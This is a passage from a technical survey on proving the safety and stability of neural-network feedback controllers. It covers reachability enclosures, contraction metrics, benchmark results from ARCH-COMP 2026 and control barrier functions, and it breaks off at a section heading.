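The plant's Lipschitz constant needs the same care as the controller's. Lechner and colleagues assume that the user provides it, so their proof is only as reliable as that number. Wei and colleagues suggest treating any error in the plant model as a disturbance. The guarantee is then as certain as the bound on that error, so a bound from a statistical fit to data gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

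## Reachable sets from Jacobian bounds

A sampled proof of stability needs a Lyapunov function. One can also prove safety by following all trajectories from a set of starting states at once. The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that the closed loop can be in at time t, for any starting state in a given set X₀ and any allowed disturbance. Computing this set exactly is usually intractable, so programs compute an enclosure, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that contains the reachable set.

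If the enclosures for all times from 0 to T contain no unsafe states, every trajectory from X₀ stays safe up to T. In continuous time, the enclosures must also cover the moments between the program's time steps. The system also stays safe at all later times if the closed loop's equations don't change over time and the enclosure at T fits inside X₀, because the same argument then applies again from T onwards.

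### Keeping the state and the command together

To move an enclosure forward in time, a program has to bound the closed loop's rate of change over a set of states. The simplest way is to bound the controller's output first and then insert that interval into the plant's equation. In the running example with x in [0.5, 1], the command u lies in [−2, −1], which is exact. Interval arithmetic then gives

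ẋ = x + u ∈ [0.5, 1] + [−2, −1] = [−1.5, 0].

The true range of ẋ = −x is [−1, −0.5], so the dependency problem makes the computed interval three times as wide as it should be. According to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, this approach essentially treats the controller as an adversary that can respond to any state with the worst command in its range.

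The mean-value form starts from the exact rate at one state and adds the largest possible change. At the centre of the interval, x = 0.75, the rate is −0.75. The closed loop has slope 1 − 2 = −1 throughout, and no state is more than 0.25 from the centre, so

ẋ ∈ −0.75 + (−1)·[−0.25, 0.25] = [−1, −0.5],

which is exact.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, state the mean-value form for differentiable functions, and the Clarke Jacobian extends it to ReLU controllers. Let X be a box of states, c a state in X, and U a box that contains the controller's outputs on X. Let [J] be an interval matrix that contains every Clarke Jacobian of the controller π on X. By the mean-value inclusion, each x in X satisfies π(x) − π(c) = M(x − c) for some matrix M in [J]. If the plant f is smooth, then

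f(x, π(x)) − f(c, π(c)) = A(x − c) + B(π(x) − π(c)),

where A and B are the averages of ∂f/∂x and ∂f/∂u along the straight line from (c, π(c)) to (x, π(x)). That line stays within X and U, so interval matrices [A] and [B] that bound the two derivatives there also contain the averages. Replacing π(x) − π(c) by M(x − c) gives

f(x, π(x)) ∈ f(c, π(c)) + ([A] + [B][J])(X − c).

The plant and controller slopes can cancel inside the bracket before the program multiplies by the range of states. In the running example, the bracket is 1 + 1·(−2) = −1.

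### When direct bounds are tighter

The mean-value form multiplies the steepest slope in the bound by the whole distance from the centre. On a wide region with many undecided units, that slope may come from an activation pattern that occurs nowhere in the region or only in a small part of it. A direct bound on the output can then be tighter. For the running controller on [−1, 1], the slope bound is [−4, 0], so the mean-value form centred at 0 gives a range of [−4, 4] for u. Direct interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2], which is the exact range.

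The mean-value form can also be looser than direct interval arithmetic for smooth functions. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan evaluate (x₁ + x₂)² with both inputs in [−0.1, 0.1]. Direct interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 0.04], while the mean-value form gives [−0.08, 0.08]. They narrow the latter to [−0.06, 0.06] with a refinement that moves the inputs away from the centre one at a time, keeping the later inputs there.

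A program can compute both the direct and mean-value bounds and keep their intersection. For x in [−0.5, 1], the direct bounds put the running example's ẋ in [−2.5, 2], and the mean-value form centred at 0 puts it in [−3, 1.5], so ẋ must lie in [−2.5, 1.5]. The centre doesn't have to be the midpoint of the box. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* uses corners instead, and in some of its experiments, combining the bounds from a few corners tightened the result considerably with little extra computation.

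Splitting the region tightens the mean-value form more than it tightens direct bounds. For smooth functions, halving the width of a box typically halves the excess width of a direct bound but quarters that of the mean-value form. With a ReLU network, the gain comes from the boxes where every unit is decided, because the slope bound is exact there. Suppose we cut [−1, 1] at −0.1 and 0.1. The mean-value form is then exact on the two outer pieces and gives [−0.3, 0.3] on the middle one. Together, the three pieces give the exact range of ẋ, [−1, 1], compared with [−3, 3] without splitting. Direct bounds on the same three pieces give [−1.9, 1.9].

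Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, found that splitting the starting set can be a better use of time than computing tighter bounds. Their bounds were looser than those from earlier semidefinite programs but much faster to compute, and splitting more than compensated for the looseness.

### How errors build up

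Each enclosure is the starting set for the next step, so any states it wrongly includes are carried forward, and the excess grows. With steps of 0.1 time units, the running example follows x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u = 0.9x, and the true set becomes 10% narrower at each step. If a program bounds x and u separately, an interval of width w grows to 1.1w + 0.2w = 1.3w. After ten steps from [0.5, 1], the true set is about [0.17, 0.35] and the computed one is about [−3.2, 3.7].

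The mean-value form stays exact for all ten steps because the interval never reaches the kink at 0. Starting from [−1, 1], however, each unit can be active or inactive, and the slope of one step lies between 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 and 1.1. The computed interval therefore grows by 10% per step, even though every trajectory converges.

Errors also arise from the shape of the enclosure. Suppose a system with two states rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Tighter bounds on each step cannot remove this wrapping effect as long as the enclosures are upright boxes. Boxes that rotate with the system avoid it, as do zonotopes, which record how the states depend on each other.

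A program can also lose these relations when it passes a set from the plant analysis to the network analysis. According to *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021), this happens in every control cycle if the two analyses represent sets differently, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. The paper presents an algorithm that connects the two representations more precisely.

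Shortening the time step makes each step more accurate but requires more steps, so it does not always help. Contraction, the property that trajectories approach each other, can limit the growth of errors if the analysis accounts for it.

### Three tools that use slope information

In *RINO*, Goubault and Putot apply the mean-value form to the entire map from the starting state to the state at time t. Their program expands the solution as a Taylor series in time and uses zonotopes to bound both the solution and its derivatives with respect to the starting state. Upper limits on the size of these derivatives give an enclosure, and lower limits give an inner approximation, which is a set of values that the system certainly reaches.

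For example, suppose one starting value can vary by up to 0.5 in either direction from a centre whose trajectory ends at 3. If the absolute value of the derivative of the final value with respect to the starting value stays between 0.8 and 1.2, every trajectory ends in [2.4, 3.6], and every value in [2.6, 3.4] is the end of some trajectory. If any value in [2.6, 3.4] is unsafe, the program has disproved safety.

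Goubault and Putot tested RINO on standard benchmarks with two to six states, including a cruise controller and a car that must climb a hill. Run times ranged from 0.1 to 35 seconds. For one system with two states and a sigmoid network, RINO took 0.6 seconds to prove that, after seven time units, the first state must lie between 0.102 and 0.153 and can take every value from 0.121 to 0.134. It was 13 to 638 times faster than two earlier tools, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*. Its enclosures were about as tight as those of Verisig 2.0, sometimes tighter, and about 2 to 10 times narrower than those of ReachNN*. RINO requires differentiable activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU.

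*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses a Lipschitz constant instead of signed slopes. It covers ReLU networks but requires a linear discrete-time plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x). To find one side of the next enclosure, it minimises q(x) = v·(Ax + Bπ(x)) for a fixed direction v. An extension of LipSDP gives a Lipschitz constant L for q as a whole, so the plant and controller terms can partly cancel. Branch-and-bound then uses L and the value of q at the centre of each box to find the minimum to within a chosen tolerance. A loose L therefore slows the search but does not make the computed minimum less accurate.

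To reduce the wrapping effect, the program chooses the directions v from simulated trajectories, which gives rotated boxes. The simulations affect only how tight the boxes are, because the proof covers every state in each box.

Entesari and colleagues analysed five steps of a system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units. The analysis took 0.99 seconds with a tolerance of 0.1 and 1.52 seconds with a tolerance of 0.001. Two earlier methods, Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds. Training a network with a smaller Lipschitz constant reduced the number of splits at the finest tolerance from 8,800 to 2,900. The largest test was a quadrotor model with six states over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, from a very small starting box. The method splits the state space directly, so it suits systems with few states.

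The immrax toolbox handles nonlinear plants in continuous time. It replaces a system of n states with an embedding system of 2n equations, one for each end of each state's interval. The upper end of xᵢ rises at the largest rate that the bounds allow on the face of the box where xᵢ has its upper value. A single trajectory of the embedding system therefore encloses all trajectories of the original system.

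Restricting the bound to a face recovers some of the interaction between the plant and the controller. In the running example each face is a single point, so the enclosure from [0.5, 1] is exactly [0.5e⁻ᵗ, e⁻ᵗ]. With more states, the result also depends on how the program combines the plant and the controller. For the two-state system with closed-loop matrix [−2, 1; −2, −5], *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* tests for boxes around the origin that no trajectory leaves. Bounding the command over the whole box proves this for no box. Bounding it separately on each face proves it for boxes whose first side is 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as the second. Combining the plant and controller before bounding raises the upper limit to 2.5 times.

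For the network itself, immrax can use linear bound propagation, which covers ReLU. The derivative bounds are then for the plant, and linear functions enclosing the controller's output replace [J]. An earlier implementation of the method handled a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan tested immrax on a four-state vehicle model with a neural controller that steers around an obstacle. The table lists run times in seconds by the number of pieces the starting set was split into.

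| Pieces | Earlier implementation | immrax on a CPU | immrax on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 81 | 3.44 | 0.63 | 0.031 |
| 625 | 27.1 | 4.60 | 0.095 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

Even without splitting, the enclosures showed that the vehicle avoids the obstacle, and splitting tightened them. However, immrax does not bound rounding errors, and it integrates the embedding system numerically without bounding the integration error. A strict proof would have to bound both.

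### Results from the 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the July 2026 results for neural controllers. Four tools ran on the same hardware and attempted 12 benchmarks, some with several instances that have different controllers or starting conditions. The organisers chose not to rank the tools. The counts below come from the report's result tables.

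| Tool | Main method for the network | Instances listed | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bound propagation | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Linear bound propagation | 6 | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

The counts for immrax are uncertain because Sasaki and colleagues report one instance, attitude control of a rigid body, as disproved in the table but verified in the text.

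CORA and CROWN-Reach settled the most instances. Both bound the network's output while recording how it depends on the state, which gives them much of the benefit of the mean-value form without a bound on the network's Jacobian. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach do use derivatives for the plant, which they follow using Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. RINO and ReachLipBnB did not take part, so the results don't show how they would compare.

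immrax was very fast on some instances. It took 0.12 seconds for the cruise controller, compared with 0.49 for JuliaReach and about 3 for each of the others. But it solved a different problem, because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while the benchmarks update the command at fixed intervals and hold it in between. This can change the answer. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its specification, while immrax found that it fails under continuous feedback.

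Two benchmarks remain unsolved in their original form: a spacecraft docking task with a nonlinear safety condition, and a cart balancing a pole. The cart's controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times over the ten-second test. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent updates make the enclosures looser. CORA's only proof for the cart system covers a starting box with sides 40% of the original length, which is less than 3% of the original four-dimensional volume.

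The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025. How a network was trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. On a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with standard reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained to tolerate uncertainty in the state. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the standard controller, with the starting set split into 640 pieces, and 22 seconds for the robust one, with 25 pieces.

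## Contraction: proving that trajectories converge

A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. An engineer can prove this by checking one inequality at every state. This check does not follow trajectories, so it avoids the errors that build up in reachable-set computations. Because the inequality contains the closed loop's Jacobian, the proof requires signed bounds on the controller's slopes.

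In the one-dimensional running example, the closed loop has slope −1 everywhere, so the gap between two trajectories x and y satisfies d(x − y)/dt = −(x − y) and shrinks like e⁻ᵗ.

### The inequality and its terms

Write the closed loop as ẋ = F(x), and let A(x) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·J be its Jacobian, where J is the Jacobian of the controller. If two trajectories are a tiny displacement δ apart, then δ̇ = A(x)δ. The contraction metric M(x) is a symmetric matrix that determines how to measure δ: its length is √(δᵀM(x)δ). If M is the identity matrix I, this is the ordinary length. Other choices give some directions more weight, and the weights can vary with the state. The closed loop is contracting with rate c > 0 if

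S(x) = M(x)A(x) + A(x)ᵀM(x) + Ṁ(x) + 2cM(x) ⪯ 0

at every state, where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue.

The first two terms describe how the dynamics stretch or shrink δ. The third, Ṁ, describes how the metric changes as the state moves. Each entry of Ṁ is the dot product of F(x) with the gradient of the corresponding entry of M. The squared length changes at the rate δᵀ(MA + AᵀM + Ṁ)δ. The last term requires the squared length to fall at least as fast as e⁻²ᶜᵗ, and so the length at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. There must also be positive numbers a and b such that aI ⪯ M(x) ⪯ bI, which keeps lengths in the metric within fixed factors of ordinary lengths.

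An example from Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, shows why the choice of metric matters. The system is

ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁²,

with both states between −2 and 2. Its Jacobian is [−1, 0; 2x₁, −1]. With M = I, the inequality for c = 0.4 holds only where |x₁| ≤ 0.6, because further out a small difference in x₁ quickly creates a larger one in x₂. The metric M = [12, 0; 0, 1] gives differences in x₁ about 3.5 times as much weight. Then

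S(x) = [−14.4, 2x₁; 2x₁, −1.2].

The diagonal entries are negative and the determinant, 17.28 − 4x₁², is at least 1.28, so both eigenvalues are negative throughout the box.

### What contraction gives

If the inequality holds on the whole state space, the distance between any two trajectories, measured in the metric, shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. The ordinary distance may rise at first, but never above √(b/a) times its starting value. If the equations do not change over time, all trajectories converge to a single equilibrium. If a desired motion is a trajectory of the closed loop, all other trajectories converge to it, as a tracking controller should ensure.

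The proof does not require knowing where the equilibrium is or treating it separately. Unlike a Lyapunov condition, the contraction inequality keeps its margin at the equilibrium because it depends on slopes, which do not vanish there. In the running example with M = 1, S equals −2 + 2c at every state, including x = 0.

Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. Suppose changing a disturbance by 1 changes the closed loop's rate of change by at most ℓ. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, show that if the disturbances on two trajectories differ by at most d, the distance between the trajectories eventually falls to ℓd/c or less. They measure distance in a fixed norm, which here means a constant metric. If a disturbance w of size at most 0.1 is added to the running example, giving ẋ = −x + w, the state ends up within 0.1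 of the origin.

A similar calculation covers errors in the plant model. Suppose that the largest eigenvalue of S(x) is at most −η throughout the region. Preciado proves that the real system contracts at the same rate or faster if

η > μδ₀ + 2bδ₁,

where δ₀ bounds the model's error in the rate of change, δ₁ bounds its error in the Jacobian, and μ bounds how quickly M varies with the state. A constant metric has μ = 0, so only the Jacobian error counts. In the two-state example, η = 0.05 and b = 12, so the Jacobian may be wrong by about 0.002. If the engineer accepts a slower rate, errors up to about 0.035 still leave the system contracting. Fitting a model closely to measured rates does not by itself bound δ₁, because a small error can still have a steep slope.

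### Davydov's eigenvalue test

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, trains a controller and a metric together for plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + Bu. The metric is M(x) = N(x)ᵀN(x) + εI, where N is a second neural network whose outputs fill a square matrix. The small constant ε > 0 ensures that M is always positive definite. For a given box of states, the method bounds every entry of S(x):

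1. Interval arithmetic gives an interval [l, h] for the input to each unit of the controller.
2. If the activation function σ is smooth and convex, its slope never decreases, so the unit's slope lies in [σ′(l), σ′(h)].
3. Multiplying the weight matrices and these slope intervals from right to left gives an interval matrix that contains the controller's Jacobian at every state in the box.
4. The same steps bound N and its derivatives, and hence M and Ṁ. Interval sums and products then combine all the bounds.

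The third step gives the same result as dual intervals, but for all columns at once. An earlier method by Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate was looser because it used the activation function's global slope range for every unit.

S(x) now lies in an interval matrix, which contains infinitely many matrices, so Davydov replaces them all with one constant symmetric matrix G. Each diagonal entry of G is the upper bound on the corresponding entry of S(x), and each off-diagonal entry is the largest absolute value that the bounds allow. Because its off-diagonal entries are never negative, G is a Metzler matrix. If G has no positive eigenvalue, then S(x) ⪯ 0 at every state in the box.

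The proof takes one line. For any vector v,

vᵀS(x)v = Σᵢ Sᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ ≤ Σᵢ Gᵢᵢvᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Gᵢⱼ|vᵢ||vⱼ| = |v|ᵀG|v| ≤ 0,

where |v| is v with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For Preciado's example, G = [−14.4, 4; 4, −1.2]. Its eigenvalues are about −15.5 and −0.08, so a single eigenvalue calculation proves contraction on the whole box.

With two states, testing G instead of the interval matrix is no stricter, because changing the sign of the off-diagonal entry in a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix does not change the eigenvalues. With three or more states, testing G can be stricter. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 has eigenvalues −3, 0 and 0, so it meets the requirement. The corresponding G has −1 on the diagonal and +1 elsewhere, and it fails because its largest eigenvalue is 1.

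If the test fails on a box, the program can cut each side in half and test the 2ⁿ smaller boxes. But splitting does not restore the signs that G discards, so the 3 × 3 example still fails the test.

The training loss is the sum of the positive eigenvalues of the matrices G over all boxes. A loss of zero is therefore a proof, apart from rounding errors. Davydov tested the method on an inverted pendulum with a controller that had two hidden layers of 16 softplus units. Training started with a tiny rectangle of states around the upright position, divided into 256 boxes, and enlarged the rectangle each time the loss reached zero. After 20,000 passes, the certified rectangle extended to 160 degrees from upright on either side and to speeds of 5.33 radians per second. The motor's torque limit was four times the greatest torque that gravity can exert.

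For simplicity, Davydov sets c = 0 in the derivation, though the same steps work for positive c. With c = 0, a loss of zero proves only that distances in the metric do not grow. A margin would give a rate of convergence. Preciado shows that if the largest eigenvalue of S(x) is at most −η, the certified rate rises by η/(2b).

### Bounding an asymmetric matrix instead

The matrix S(x) contains M and the Jacobian several times, so interval bounds on it suffer from the dependency problem. Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce this by bounding a different matrix. They write the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ + aI, where Θ(x) is a triangular matrix that comes from a neural network, and define

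H = a(A + cI) + Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(A + cI)).

The matrix S equals H + Hᵀ, so vᵀSv = 2vᵀHv for any v. Therefore, S ⪯ 0 if and only if vᵀHv ≤ 0 for every v. The two conditions are equivalent at every state, but bounds on H can be much tighter than bounds on S.

Their example has one state and a = 0, so S and 2H are the same number. Let Θ lie in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and the slope A in [−1, 1], with c = 0.5. Written out, S has three kinds of terms:

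2Θ²A + 2ΘΘ̇ + 2cΘ² ∈ [−2, 2] + [−4, −1.5] + [0.25, 1] = [−5.75, 1.5].

The upper bound of 1.5 requires Θ to be 1 in the first and last terms and 0.5 in the middle one. The other form adds the terms before multiplying by Θ:

2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(A + c)) ∈ 2·[0.5, 1]·([−2, −1.5] + [−0.5, 1.5]) = [−5, 0].

The upper bound is now 0, which is just enough to prove contraction.

Harapanahalli and colleagues also avoid the loss of signs in Davydov's test. The largest value of vᵀHv over unit vectors v is a convex function of H, so when H ranges over an interval matrix, this value is greatest at a corner, where every entry is at its lower or upper limit. An n × n matrix has n² entries, so the interval matrix has 2^(n²) corners, which is more than 10³⁰ for ten states.

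A theorem that Jiří Rohn published in 1994 reduces this number to 2ⁿ, or 1,024 for ten states. Let C be the centre of the interval matrix and R the matrix of half-widths. For any H in the interval matrix and any v,

vᵀHv = vᵀCv + vᵀ(H − C)v ≤ vᵀCv + |v|ᵀR|v|.

Let D be the diagonal matrix of the signs of v, so that |v| = Dv. The right side becomes vᵀ(C + DRD)v, and C + DRD is a corner of the interval matrix, so checking one corner for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns is enough. Half of these checks are redundant because reversing all signs gives the same corner. The result is exact for the interval matrix, and it gives the correct answer in the example where every entry is −1. The number of sign patterns still doubles with each additional state and reaches about a million per box with 20 states.

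### The ten-state quadrotor

The quadrotor model has ten states: three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. Four commands set the rates of change of the thrust and angles. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained a controller and a metric, each with two hidden layers of 32 units, using linear bound propagation in immrax to bound H. The final region allows positions up to 10 units from the centre along each axis, velocities up to 5, tilts up to 22.5 degrees and turns up to 90 degrees. The program divided only the two tilt angles, into ten intervals each, so 100 boxes covered the region. A Lipschitz grid with 200 intervals per axis would need about 10²³ boxes.

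Training and verification took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, including 62 seconds to compile the program. The certified rate was c = 0.1, with a = 1 and b = 50. With these values, the ordinary distance between two trajectories may grow sevenfold at first, and the guaranteed bound falls below the starting distance only after about 20 seconds. A strict proof would also need a final check with outward rounding.

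Davydov's pendulum and this quadrotor both had controllers trained to pass the test, so they give little evidence about whether a controller trained another way would pass. A verifier for existing controllers could use branch-and-bound, and Li and colleagues list contraction among the properties that α,β-CROWN can check.

To follow a planned motion x′(t) with commands u′(t), the quadrotor uses

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′.

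When x = x′, this gives u = u′, so the planned motion is a trajectory of the new closed loop. The extra term u′ − π(x′) depends only on time, and if B is constant it leaves the Jacobian unchanged. But it changes how the state moves and so could change Ṁ. The proof therefore requires a metric that does not vary in the directions in which the commands act. For the quadrotor, a metric that depends only on positions and velocities works. The controller then evaluates the network only twice at each moment, whereas some earlier methods had to search for a shortest path in the metric during flight.

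### Admitting ReLU controllers

Davydov's main slope bounds require a twice-differentiable, convex activation function, such as softplus or a smooth version of leaky ReLU. For other smooth functions, such as tanh, he takes the smallest and largest slopes on the input interval. Harapanahalli and colleagues assume that the closed loop is continuously differentiable. Both assumptions rule out ReLU controllers, because A(x) does not exist at the kinks.

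With a constant metric, the proof extends to kinks. Define

μ(A) = the largest value of vᵀMAv / vᵀMv over all v ≠ 0.

This is the logarithmic norm of A in the metric M, and for constant M the contraction inequality is equivalent to μ(A) ≤ −c. For each fixed v, the fraction is linear in A, so if it is at most −c for a set of matrices, it is also at most −c for their weighted averages and limits. Clarke elements are weighted averages of such limits, so if μ(A(x)) ≤ −c wherever A(x) exists in an open region, the inequality also holds for every Clarke element at every point of the region.

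The mean-value inclusion takes us from slopes to trajectories. For two states x and y in a convex region, it gives F(y) − F(x) = A(y − x) for a weighted average A of Clarke elements, so μ(A) ≤ −c. With z = y − x, the squared distance between two trajectories therefore changes at the rate

d(zᵀMz)/dt = 2zᵀMAz ≤ −2c·zᵀMz,

and the distance falls at least as fast as e⁻ᶜᵗ. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, prove a more general theorem that covers every norm. They also prove the converse, so checking the differentiable points loses nothing.

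Suppose a controller has slope −3 for negative x and −2 for positive x, so that the closed loop in the running example has slopes −2 and −1. The Clarke set of the closed loop at 0 is [−2, −1], so the system contracts at rate 1. With several states, switching between two stable linear systems can make the state grow. Requiring the same M for all the linear pieces rules this out.

To use Davydov's test or the corner checks with ReLU, an engineer can fix M and give each undecided unit the slope interval [0, 1]. The resulting interval matrix contains every Clarke element, but loose bounds may still make the proof fail, as they do for the original running controller near 0. Training is also harder, because a ReLU unit's slope limits are always 0 or 1 and a small change to the weights usually doesn't change them. Gradient descent therefore can't learn from the loss how to move a kink out of a box.

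A constant metric may be less restrictive than it seems. If a pendulum's motor is strong enough, a controller that cancels gravity makes the closed loop linear, and one constant metric then works for every state. Preciado trained small neural metrics for a model of two connected power generators, with 20 runs for each of three boxes. On the smallest box, all 20 runs of the main method succeeded, but so did a constant matrix he chose by hand. On both larger boxes, the hand-picked matrix failed, and so did the neural metrics at first. When the verifier could use eight times as many pieces, two of the 20 runs succeeded on the middle box. Another constant matrix might work on the larger boxes.

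If the metric varies smoothly with the state, the inequality still extends to every Clarke element, because S(x) is linear in A apart from terms that are continuous in x. Proving that trajectories converge then needs a separate proof, since the theorem by Davydov and colleagues covers only fixed norms. The metric network should be smooth so that Ṁ exists.

### A certified region that trajectories can leave

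When the inequality holds only in a region, the proof covers a trajectory only while it stays there. Preciado's two-state example contracts on the whole box, but at the corner (2, 2) the second state has ẋ₂ = −2 + 4 = 2, so the trajectory immediately leaves through the top. The pendulum's angle changes at a rate equal to the speed, so at the largest certified angle, any positive speed takes the state out of the rectangle, whatever the controller does. Some of the quadrotor's simulated trajectories also left the certified region. They came back and converged to the planned motion, but the proof does not cover them.

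If the metric varies with the state, keeping both trajectories inside the region may not be enough, because the proof adds up small displacements along a path between them, and that path must stay inside too. A constant metric on a convex region avoids this problem because the straight segment between the trajectories stays inside. *On Weakly Contracting Dynamics for Convex Optimization* (2024) states the almost-everywhere condition for sets that are convex and forward invariant, so both the trajectories and the segment between them stay inside.

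We therefore still need to find a forward-invariant set inside the contraction region. With a constant metric, contraction can provide one. If the region contains an equilibrium, the distance to it always shrinks, so any ball around it in the metric that lies inside the region is forward invariant. In Preciado's example, the largest such ball is the ellipse 12x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4, which covers about 23% of the box. Davydov and Bullo suggest looking for a ball around a state x̄ where the system moves slowly. At distance r from x̄, the distance changes at a rate of at most −cr + ‖F(x̄)‖, so a ball of radius r is forward invariant if ‖F(x̄)‖ ≤ cr.

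For tracking, the corresponding set is a tube around the planned motion. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove convergence from every starting state within a distance R of the plan, measured in the metric, if the tube of radius R stays inside the certified region. Distances in the metric are hard to compute, so they also give a simpler condition. If ordinary balls of radius r around the plan stay inside the region, trajectories that start within r·√(a/b) of the plan converge. For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians restricts r, so the guaranteed starting distance is only about 0.055 in the model's units. The true tube may be much wider in some directions, but this simpler guarantee covers a tiny part of a region 20 units across.

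An invariant set can also come from a separate argument, such as the one Preciado uses for the generator model, which relies on an energy function that never increases as the system evolves. States inside the smallest box with energy below about 0.012 can never leave the box, so the contraction proof applies to them for all time.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, check the boundary of a box. By Nagumo's theorem, the box is forward invariant if the rate of change never points outwards on any of its faces. Their program bounds the rate of change on each face using linear bounds on the controller, which may be a ReLU network. Upright boxes fail for systems like the pendulum, so the program can first change coordinates. For example, the system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 3x₂ has no forward-invariant upright box around the origin.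 In the coordinates y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂, it becomes ẏ₁ = −y₁ and ẏ₂ = −2y₂, and every box around the origin is forward invariant. These boxes are parallelograms in the original coordinates.

Training can also aim for invariance. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) train controllers together with polytopes that the state provably never leaves, even under disturbances. Harapanahalli and colleagues name forward invariance of the certified region as a next step for their contraction method.

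## Barrier functions: proving that the state stays in a safe set

A contraction proof covers a trajectory only while it stays in the certified region. A barrier function h proves that the state never leaves the set C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, whether or not the state converges. If C is forward invariant and contains no unsafe states, every trajectory that starts in C is safe for all time.

### The condition for a smooth barrier

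Write the closed loop as ẋ = F(x), with F Lipschitz, and let h be continuously differentiable. Along a trajectory, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·F(x). The barrier condition is

∇h(x)·F(x) ≥ −α·h(x) for every x in C,

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside C, h is large and may fall quickly. The closer the state comes to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

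The condition makes e^(αt)·h(x(t)) nondecreasing, because its derivative is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh) ≥ 0. Hence h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−αt)·h(x(0)), and a trajectory that starts with h > 0 keeps h > 0 forever. A trajectory that starts on the boundary also stays in C if states with h > 0 exist arbitrarily close to its starting point, because trajectories from nearby starting points stay close together over any finite time.

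Many papers replace αh by a function α(h) that increases with h and is zero at h = 0. This function must not be too steep at zero. For example, if h = x³ and ẋ = −1, then C is the set x ≥ 0, and ḣ = −3x² = −3h^(2/3) on C. The condition holds with α(h) = 3h^(2/3), yet the state leaves C. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) requires α to be Lipschitz, which rules this case out.

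In the running example, let C be the interval [−1, 1] and h = 1 − x². Then ḣ = −2x(x + u), which equals 2x² for the running controller, so the condition holds. The condition contains the controller's value but not its slope. For invariance alone, checking the two boundary states is enough, because ∇h is not zero there. At x = 1 the command is −2 and the state moves inwards. Both units are decided at x = 1 and at x = −1, so the kink at 0 that made the stability proofs difficult doesn't matter here. A barrier proof does need the slope of h, and h is often a neural network too.

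### Letting a filter choose the command

For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, h is a control barrier function if at every state in C some allowed command u satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x).

This inequality is linear in u, so a small quadratic program, called a safety filter, can find at each moment the command closest to the learned controller's output among those that satisfy the inequality. For ẋ = u with the constraint x ≤ 1, h = 1 − x and α = 1, the filter requires u ≤ 1 − x. If the network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.9, the filter returns 0.1.

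With a filter, the safety proof concerns h and the plant, so the network can be any size. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained controllers together with their filters for groups of vehicles with up to 1,200 states and 400 commands. Earlier methods for training through a filter had typically handled at most 16 states. Li, Kan and colleagues rely on a safety theorem that assumes a smooth h and continuous time, and they use Clarke Jacobians only to prove that training converges.

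### Barriers with kinks

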